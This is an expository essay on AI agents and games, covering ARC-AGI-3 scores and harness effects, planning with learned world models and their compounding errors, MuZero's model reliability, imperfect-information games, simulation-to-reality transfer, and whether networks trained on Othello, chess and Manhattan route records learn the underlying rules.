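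ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities an agent needs in ARC-AGI-3. The agent has to explore, because it only gets information by acting. It also has to turn what it sees into a model that predicts what will happen next, identify a goal from very sparse rewards, and plan a route to it, correcting the plan along the way. DreamerV3 needed up to 100 million steps to learn to do this in Minecraft, while a person needs only a modest number of actions in ARC-AGI-3.

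The scoring rewards agents that learn with few actions. For each level,

score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is a baseline set by people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that also needs 20 gets 100%, one that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 4%. A level that the agent doesn't finish earns nothing, and later levels count for more than earlier ones. People can solve all the games, so a score of 100% means that an agent learned them about as efficiently as the human baseline.

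A low score therefore doesn't tell us how many levels an agent finished. An agent would get about 63% if it solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest. The formula also leaves out everything that happens between actions, so a model can produce many pages of reasoning before each move without losing points, although the computation costs money.

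| When | System | Harness | Games | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50%, as rescored in April | |
| Between March and July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Official | Semi-private | 0.43% | |
| Between March and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Official | Semi-private | 0.18% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% | |
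| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Standard (official) | Semi-private | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| July 2026 | Tycho | Its own | Public demo | 100% | $2,986 |

The semi-private games are unpublished, but companies receive them through their servers when their models are tested. Tycho's developers reported its result themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified it.

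Early models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, even though they could already write complex software. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays alongside the models' written reasoning to find out why the scores were so low. Within a few months, the best score had risen to 30.16%, and by September it was more than twice that.

### What the harness adds

GPT-6 Astra's score rose another 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, when ARC Prize switched from its Standard harness to its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). The higher-scoring run used a lower reasoning-effort setting and cost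 less, so the gain did not come from more reasoning about each move.

OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and compaction for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own models, so the two runs of Astra by ARC Prize, an outside organisation that found the same effect, are better evidence.

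Memory matters a great deal in a game without instructions. Suppose an agent works out by experiment on the first level that a button swaps two shapes only if they have the same colour. If it notes only "button swaps shapes", it may have to repeat the experiments on the next level. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, 20 wasted actions cut the score from 100% to 25%, so a small loss of memory can look like a severe lack of intelligence.

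The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness works the same way for all of them. The other score is closer to what a customer could get from Astra by using all of OpenAI's features. It also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players don't have to forget their reasoning between moves. But it measures the model and its memory system together, and a rival model might gain just as much from a system designed for it.

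Retained reasoning and compaction differ from the kind of help that Togelius and colleagues criticize. A tool that reads the map in Pokémon is useless outside Pokémon, but they contain no information about any game and work equally well for a long programming task. Astra's 99.9% therefore doesn't depend on engineers solving part of the puzzle in advance. It still supports the more modest claim that a language model's results in a game don't measure the model alone.

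ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems that rely more on their harnesses. Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, keeps one growing conversation for each game. It can call a second component to write a world model as a program and test it for errors before using it to plan. Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, records every frame and accepts a guess about the rules only if the guess reproduces everything that has happened so far. It takes more actions in the real game only after a guess passes this test.

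Both designs exploit the scoring rule, since checking a guess against the record uses no actions. Neither is tied to a particular game, but both assume that short, exact rules govern what the agent sees. They also ran on the public demo games, which developers can study for as long as they like while adjusting their software. Tycho's 100% is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's score on unpublished games.

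A harness can also make a model play worse. When a model attempts an illegal move, the harness usually adds the move and an error message to the record and asks for another try. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) measures whether such a message helps, using what it calls the corrective gain,

*G* = log *p*(failed move, before the message) − log *p*(failed move, after it),

where *p* is the probability that the model will choose the move. If the message lowers this probability from 0.4 to 0.1, then with natural logarithms *G* is about 1.4. If the probability instead rises from 0.2 to 0.4, *G* is about −0.7, and the message has made the mistake more likely.

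In earlier experiments with small models on program repair and software tool use, *G* was negative for every model trained to follow instructions, mainly because the text of the failed action was now in the model's input, which made the model more likely to repeat it. The new study examines the same problem in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. It also cites XiangqiBench, a test based on Chinese chess, where rejected moves made up a third of all calls in the failed trials of one protocol. Some of the poor results of language models in games may thus come from the way the harness reports errors, and would then be weaker evidence of how well the models understand the game.

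### What the new scores change

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games like those in ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that gave it only its own notes. Togelius and colleagues wrote that when a language model meets a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". That was a fair summary of the ARC-AGI-3 scores in spring 2026, but it is no longer true of games of this kind. Language models' lack of training on game states and actions also seems a less convincing reason to expect failure, since newer models may have had such training or may not need it.

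The older objection to inferring general ability from skill at one game still applies. KataGo plays only Go. Astra plays unfamiliar puzzle games, but it is a general-purpose language model also built for writing, programming and mathematics. Its success shows that a broadly trained system can be good at games, whereas Dreyfus disputed the inference from skill at games to general ability.

The argument about programming now has a weak point too. If a model can write a simulator for a game it has just encountered, its programming skill gives it the fast, exact simulator that tree search needs for planning. The earlier experiments with code world models did this from written rules, and Tycho does it from observation. Skill at programming may therefore carry over to many games. But nobody has shown that a model can write down the rules of *Red Dead Redemption* after playing it for an hour.

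No system has yet passed the test with the top 100 games. ARC-AGI-3 lets a model think for as long as its owner will pay, whereas many popular games keep moving while the player thinks and last much longer than a grid puzzle. According to NYU Tandon's summary, language models lack the ability to build up and refine knowledge over a long period of play. Astra's improvement with retained reasoning suggests that better memory systems can close part of this gap, but the puzzles it was tested on are a poor guide to how much. *AI GameStore* doesn't settle the matter either, because its seven models date from before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and newer models might do much better on its games.

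SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, offers some evidence from three-dimensional games. It builds on a Gemini language model, sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. Popular Science reports that it can play games it was not specifically trained on, and that the company credits Gemini's reasoning for the agent's better understanding of new environments. But SIMA agents mainly carry out a user's instructions, such as finding an object or building a shelter, which is easier in a new game than working out what to aim for and then winning. Google DeepMind (2026) is cautious about uses outside games, writing that the tasks its agents learn there "may one day transfer" to real-world problems.

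It is also unclear how far ARC-AGI-3 still tests learning in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have seen what the puzzles look like from the public games, and could train their models on thousands of similar ones. A model cannot memorize solutions to the unpublished test games, but it may have had plenty of practice with puzzles of the same kind. Astra's score would then show that it learns new grid puzzles quickly, but would be weaker evidence about other kinds of games.

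Changing the rules of a game is one way around this problem. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes a proposal inspired by Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. An AI would have to play by any new set of rules on the spot, such as noughts and crosses where getting three in a row loses, or a version played on a cube. The variations are practically endless, so a developer can't train for each one. This would test how well a model follows and reasons about given rules, while ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can discover them. A harder version would change the rules mid-game without warning, which would require both skills.

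Results outside games are another reason not to treat a high game score as a measure of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which models control a simulated two-armed robot. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, this was better than most systems built specifically for robot control. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, despite its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The launch reports give no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.2, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives none for Astra's successor, so it is not yet known whether the better robot controller is also better at unfamiliar games. Although RoboDojo scores may also depend on the harness, Astra's ability to learn new puzzles about as efficiently as a person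 did not make it good at controlling robot arms.

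## Why outcomes are hard to simulate before acting

A careful search still produces a bad plan if its forecasts are wrong, so the four views differ first over how far an agent can trust the outcomes it predicts. But even with an exact simulator, an agent faces far too many possible futures to examine.

### Too many futures

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a typical Go position about 250. Looking four moves ahead, two by each player, produces

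35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million lines of play in chess
250⁴ ≈ 3.9 billion lines of play in Go.

AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second in chess. At that speed, evaluating the final position of every possible sequence of four moves, two by each player, would take about 19 seconds in chess and more than 13 hours in Go. Each further move multiplies the time by 35 in chess and by 250 in Go.

Learned predictions reduce this work. If the network's move probabilities narrow the search to three plausible moves per turn, only 3⁴ = 81 lines remain over four turns. A value function then lets the program stop after a few moves and estimate the outcome. But the program may ignore a good move because its network gives it a low probability, which is part of how KataGo lost its rings of stones.

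In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), the roboticist Stein compares AlphaZero's reliance on learned predictions with a case study of D.H., a chess player who went from weak player to one of Canada's leading masters over nine years. D.H. analysed positions no more extensively than before, but he knew much more about them.

Physical actions don't come as a short list of legal moves. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and each can turn forwards, turn backwards or stay still. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at every step. Four steps might cover less than a second of movement, and they allow about 23 trillion sequences.

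Stein suggests planning with larger actions. A person leaving a building thinks about the door, the hallway and the stairs, not about which foot to move first. Stein and his colleagues applied this idea to a simulated robot that had to reach a point about 100 metres away in an unexplored part of a university building. Each boundary between explored and unexplored space counted as one action, and a learned predictor estimated the chance that the boundary led to the goal.

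For example, suppose that exploring an office costs 10 metres of walking and has a 10% chance of success, while exploring a hallway costs 30 metres and has an 80% chance. The expected distances are:

Office first: 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 metres
Hallway first: 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32 metres

The robot should try the hallway first, even though the office is nearer. A simpler robot that treated all unexplored space as empty kept walking into offices and turning back. But these actions would be useless to a robot washing dishes, and Stein leaves open how a machine could find good actions for itself.

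### How small errors grow

A learned simulator also makes wrong predictions. Suppose it predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. The chance that a whole rollout of n steps is correct is then 0.99^n, which is 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200. Real models can do better if some errors are harmless, or worse if an early error leads to situations not in the training data.

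The simulation lemma turns the error of one step into a limit on the error in a policy's value. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / [2(1 − γ)²].

V is the policy's value in the real environment, V̂ is its value in the model, and γ is the discount factor. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest sum of absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all possible next states. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong state has ε_T = 0.02, because one state has 1% too little and another has 1% too much.

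This limit is often too pessimistic, since it lets the model misplace another 1% at every step even after it has misplaced everything. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that is still in the right place. After *t* steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which gives the same 61% and 13% as before. Their improved limit is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / [1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)].

The table applies both limits to a model that predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step. The last row uses DreamerV3's discount factor.

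| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Improved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

No smaller limit on the error in a model's value estimate holds in every case. For example, a game might give 1 point per step forever, while the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of getting stuck in a state that gives none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's estimate is about 50. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can fall short of the best possible value by up to twice the limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the agent picks.

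According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the growth linear. Both are right, because the highest possible value also grows with the horizon, so an error that grows quadratically grows linearly as a share of that value. Between the first two rows of the table, the horizon becomes 10 times longer and the original limit about 100 times larger, but the limit as a share of the highest possible value grows about 11 times, from 9% to 99%.

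Jiang also disputes that this problem affects learned models more than other methods. Nearly all methods that learn from single steps, including many model-free ones, have errors that grow at least linearly with the horizon. He suspects that learned models have a bad reputation because of how researchers train them. Many models make a single prediction and learn to reduce its numerical distance from what happened. If a ball goes left half the time and right half the time, such a model can do best by predicting a ball in the middle, where it never goes. A small distance is harmless when value changes smoothly, as it may when a robot arm is a millimetre out of place, but not in a game where a slightly different image can have a very different value.

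### Why planners find a model's mistakes

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. Suppose that ten plans are each worth 0.5, and the model overrates or underrates each by 0.1 at random. The chance that it overrates at least one is 99.9%, so the chosen plan nearly always has a predicted value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.5. If the model also gives a disastrous plan a value of 0.9, the planner will choose that one. The more plans the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such a mistake. Training exploited the model's errors in the same way in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, where the controller learned to keep the simulated monsters from firing.

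One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real situations. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, tested this on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. Their program repeatedly picks a state the robot has been in, predicts a few steps from there, and trains the policy on the predictions. A task can last 1,000 steps, but the model never has to predict more than a few in a row.

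The method also uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different samples of the same experience. The program picks one network at random for each predicted step, so a policy gains little from a mistake that only one network makes. With a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after 3 million.

Janner and colleagues found that, for a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the model's rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at 1 step retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy than the shorter ones did. At 500 steps, its predictions were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. The policy's scores in the model and in the actual task were closely related, so it had not learned to exploit the model's errors.

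*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) derives a mathematical guarantee that, taken literally, favors not using the model at all. The paper could justify short rollouts only after measuring how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed, and finding that more training data slowed this growth. The right rollout length may also vary with the situation. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on this method by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the rollouts to match.

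Another remedy is replanning, in which the agent takes only the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again. A model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 95% chance of being right for a whole five-step plan, and each new observation corrects earlier mistakes. However, replanning can't undo an irreversible action. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable long before a five-step plan would reveal the problem, so the agent also needs a value function that gives lost positions a low value.

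### How reliable MuZero's learned model is

MuZero plans with a learned model that predicts only rewards, values and moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a model evaluates different policies. The study trained agents on Breakout and two control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, then compared the models' predicted rewards with the actual rewards from the environments.

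Predictions over a few steps were very accurate for the agent's own policy, but errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve a policy, since the model's predictions may not show that another policy is better.

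He and colleagues then replaced the network's move probabilities with equal initial probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random rollouts. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with an exact simulator. Restoring the move probabilities reduced the errors in Cart Pole by steering the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicted well. MuZero's move probabilities therefore limit the effect of model errors as well as saving time, which is their main benefit in AlphaZero. The full MuZero system, which also uses its value network, played much better with planning than without.

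*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder to turn the model's internal states back into boards or screens for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the predictions followed the real game fairly well to the end, despite some blurred or misplaced stones. In the Atari games, they became much worse after five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero is trained to predict.

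Some of the search trees contained impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. These did little harm, because in Gomoku the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. In Go, the model overrated some positions and underrated others, so averaging over many positions also cancelled some of the errors.

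Averaging over many simulations has limits. More simulations per move improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors built up over long rollouts. They used small networks, so a larger MuZero might search further before its scores fall.

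Chance events cause a different problem, which Jiang illustrates with an example that amounts to a simple coin game. The player sees how a coin has landed and earns 1 point for naming the side that is up, so a player who looks at the coin always wins. Suppose a model is trained to predict the reward from recorded random guesses, without data on how the coin landed. A correct model simulates a fair coin, which differs from the recorded one half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always predicts half a point has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore favours the wrong model, in which looking at the coin is useless.

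### Hidden information and other players

When a search stops partway through a chess game, the program can give each position where it stops a fixed value. This doesn't work in a game like rock, paper, scissors. Suppose A writes down a choice, hides it, and waits for B to choose. If B plays each option a third of the time, each of A's choices averages a result of 0. A search that uses these values rates always playing rock as highly as any other strategy. But B could then win every round with paper, so the value of 0 for rock is correct only if A doesn't play it too often.

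The program can instead assign values to beliefs. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities that A plays rock, paper and scissors, and suppose that B knows them. B's average gain is *r* − *s* from paper, *s* − *p* from rock and *p* − *r* from scissors. If B picks the best of these, A's value is

V(*r*, *p*, *s*) = −(the largest of *r* − *s*, *s* − *p* and *p* − *r*).

Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and B knows A's probabilities and responds optimally. A's expected score is −1 if A always plays rock, −1/4 if A plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and 0 if A plays each a third of the time. A search over these probabilities therefore finds that A should choose randomly among the three with equal probability.

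Poker programs such as DeepStack (2017) and ReBeL (2020) use the same idea. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and the program keeps a probability for each pair. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with a strong hand and 30% of the time with a weak one. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. The program's network estimates values from both players' full sets of probabilities, and the search uses them to work out how often to bet, call or fold with each hand, including how often to bluff.

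In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. There are about 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can keep a probability for each. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) reached expert level without searching ahead. Ataraxos (2025) searches ahead by using a network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces and testing moves against them.

These methods suit two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but most interactions between people are not like that. A driver merging onto a busy road has to predict whether others will make room, and their decision depends partly on what they expect the merging driver to do.

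### Using an accurate forecast

An agent can have a perfect simulator and still fail to benefit from it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both text and images try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. The tasks were Sokoban, FrozenLake (a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole), finding a way through simulated homes, and moving objects with a simulated robot arm.

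| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
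| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, both slightly. GPT-5 gained mostly in the two grid games, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points.

The models could also use a video generator to help answer questions about pictures. GPT-5 never used it, and only the two Llama models used it for more than a tenth of the questions. Average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

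Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand and used GPT-4o to classify the rest. Some models kept planning without making progress, while others misread the simulated results. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. Episodes with more simulations had lower success rates, although this may be partly because models simulate more when a task is hard.

When the researchers required the models to simulate before acting, average success fell further in all four tasks. Some of this drop may come from the test's design, because a simulated action uses up a turn in the published procedure and episodes ended after 15 steps. Models that simulated every action could therefore have had fewer real moves left.

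Tree search avoids most of these difficulties because a fixed rule decides which action to simulate next and how the result changes its estimated value. A language model has to make these decisions itself. Tycho's result in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggests that better software or training may help. The nine models in the study are much weaker than the best ones in autumn 2026, so its results may be a poor guide to how well current models use a simulator.

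### Roads, robots and rockets

In the physical world, an agent has neither an exact copy of its surroundings nor a complete set of rules. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* discusses whether simulators can still be accurate enough. It quotes a reader, Isaac King, who argues that the real world, like a game, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. In his view, a computer could therefore simulate the world and train a network on the results, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

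The article accepts that simulation can work for some mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand. During training, OpenAI kept changing the simulated cube's size, the friction and other properties, so that the real hand would resemble one more variation. In 2019 it reported that the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, and 20% with the hardest scrambles. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be exact, as long as what the robot learns in it also works outside it.

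Driving is harder to simulate because it involves other people. By 2021 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Understanding AI reports that its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver but had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters. A realistic simulation of an officer directing traffic must also predict what the officer will decide to do. Waymo's cars may have improved since the article appeared, but any improvement may not be due to simulation alone, because Waymo has also gathered more experience on real roads.

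A central sceptical argument is that simulators need to be checked against real data, which isn't always available. Waymo can check its simulator against tens of millions of miles of actual driving, but a government planning an invasion can't run trial invasions to collect data. It may not even know the starting conditions, such as the enemy's secret weapons or the morale of its troops. Simulating a rocket doesn't require modelling minds, but engineers still have to decide what to leave out. If they don't know that the way fuel sloshes in a tank matters, they may omit it, and a rocket that flies perfectly in the simulator can veer off course in reality.

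This argument gives good reason to doubt that practice in a simulator alone will produce superhuman skill at such tasks. It is less persuasive against using simulation to get more out of limited real experience. Janner and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot that needed a tenth of the usual practice, though even its "real" experience came from a physics program. A 2026 survey by Zidan and colleagues still lists the transfer of skills from simulation to reality and the accumulation of prediction errors as unsolved problems.

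For a particular task, developers can test whether policies that do better in the simulator also do better in reality. The Doom controllers that did better in the simulator did not do better in the actual game. Developers can repeat this test many times a day with a robot hand, but with a rocket each comparison requires a launch.

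## How the choice of game records shapes the learned model

A network that learns to predict moves from game records trains only on the positions the players reached. In the five-stone game, an expert who moves first always takes two stones, so a pile of four never occurs. A player who opens at random leaves a pile of four half the time.

The game has nine legal combinations of pile size and move. If A plays perfectly, the records contain only five of them: taking two from five, one or two from three, two from two, and one from one. Every game is then either "two, one, two" or "two, two, one". A network could predict these games as well as possible without tracking how many stones remain. It could learn that the first move is two, the second is one or two, and the last two moves add up to three. When moves are random, each of the nine combinations appears in at least a quarter of games, and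 this shortcut soon fails.

Researchers have used Othello, chess and street maps to test whether networks trained on larger collections of records learn the rules or only the players' habits.

### Champions and random players in Othello

Li and colleagues trained the Othello-GPT network described earlier on 20 million random games, and a second version on about 112,000 games between strong human players. When each network was tested on unseen games of the kind it was trained on, the human-game network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network. The best probes misread 9.4% of board squares for the human-game network and 1.7% for the random-game network.

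Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to map which squares affected a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many more squares mattered in the other network, which makes sense if it had learned something about strategy, since a good move depends on the whole position.

However, the random collection was nearly 180 times as large. Karvonen noted that Nanda and colleagues also got poor results when they tried to edit the board in the championship network, and he suspected that the human collection was too small. Chess has billions of recorded games, and 16 million were enough for his chess networks to form the editable board described earlier, so random games are not necessary. But he changed the game as well as the number of records, and most of the players in his records were rated between 1550 and 1900.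 Their games presumably contain many more mistakes than championship games, and so a wider range of positions.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models separately on 20,000 championship Othello games and 20,000 random ones, with no earlier training on text. The models predicted illegal moves 4.8% to 17.7% of the time after training on championship games, and 23.7% to 37.8% of the time after training on random ones. This supports Karvonen's point about size. But each model was tested on the kind of games it had trained on, and strong players' games resemble each other more than random ones do. The comparison doesn't show how a network trained on expert games would do in a position that no expert would reach.

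### Does the network keep track of the state?

A network can predict legal moves without knowing much about the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

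They therefore propose two measures that look further ahead. The first, compression, tests whether a network treats different routes to the same state alike. In the five-stone game, "take one, take two" and "take two, take one" both leave two stones with A to move. If the network allows A to take two after the first sequence but not after the second, it fails the test for this state.

The second measure, distinction, tests whether the network distinguishes different states. The next player may take one or two stones from a pile of either three or four, so the legal next moves don't distinguish the two piles. But two players in a row can each take two stones from a pile of four, and not from a pile of three. Recall is the share of such distinguishing sequences that the network accepts for the one pile and rejects for the other. Precision is the share of the sequences the network treats this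 way that are in fact legal for only the first pile. A network that always allows both moves has a recall of zero.

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to Li's two Othello networks and to three networks they trained on directions for trips through Manhattan. Each trip consists of a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying simulated traffic, and the third from random routes. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

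| Training records | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello comparison has the same gap in size as before. The street maps are better evidence, although the random collection was again the largest, with 91 million trips. The traffic collection had 31 million trips, over ten times as many as the shortest-route collection, and its network had about 17 times as many parameters. That network scored hardly any better, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the network trained on random routes learned the map so much better.

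Some of the championship network's failures may also reflect accurate predictions about people. The measures count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability of at least 1%, and a network that predicts experts well may give a legal but terrible move less than that. Two move orders that lead to the same board may also come from players of different strength, and Karvonen's network used player strength to predict the next move.

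Another test by Vafa and colleagues avoids this problem by looking only at the network's top choice for each move. As the network played, they sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, 66% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout, and at 10% only 5% did. For the network trained on random games, the figures were 99% and 97%. In Manhattan, the shortest-route network normally found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it recovered poorly from wrong turns. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns, only 8% of its trips were valid. The random-route network still completed all of its trips.

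### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Random substitutions may miss a network's worst mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for them deliberately in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal top choice proves that a network is unsound.

The adversary plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black. The adversary wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The strongest adversary chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Weaker adversaries play at random, choose the moves the network considers most or least likely, or try to make a board probe as wrong as possible.

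Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. The standard method trains the network to predict the next move in the record. The second trains it to spread probability over all legal moves, first equally among the pieces that can move and then among the squares each piece can reach. This helps the network distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, a difference that expert records don't show. The other two methods add a linear board probe and train it together with the network.

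The table gives the share of 1,000 games that the adversary won. Each game started from ten moves taken from the network's own training games. The targeted adversary here is a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

| Training games | Random adversary, standard recipe | Random adversary, all-legal-moves recipe | Targeted adversary, standard recipe | Targeted adversary, all-legal-moves recipe |
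|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 87.4% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish against other engines | 14.9% | 91.3% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 10.7% | 91.4% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the networks is sound, although those trained on the three largest collections made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary unseen games. Another 24 networks with a different, Llama-based design failed in similar ways. Training on more games helped for every kind of record. Networks trained on random games made most of their rule errors with the king, while those trained with the standard recipe on the large expert and human collections made most of theirs with pawns.

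With the standard recipe, the networks trained on large collections of purposeful play were the hardest to beat, which at first seems to reverse the result from Othello and Manhattan. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these networks only looked sound because their strong preference for good moves kept the games in familiar positions, so they started the Lichess network from random openings. The original targeted adversary's win rate rose from just under 39% with familiar openings to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

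Even so, the results don't clearly show which kind of record is better. Against the network trained on ten million random games, about half of the original targeted adversary's wins came from false announcements that the game was over. Playing well also shortens games, which gives a network fewer chances to make errors. Against random moves, the Lichess network's games lasted about 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the network trained on random games, probably because the Lichess network often checkmated its opponent.

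The training collections also contained no game longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves, and many networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point. This was clearest with the all-legal-moves recipe, which had otherwise let networks hold out longer. The rules of chess don't change after move 150, so what these networks learned apparently depended on the length of the game.

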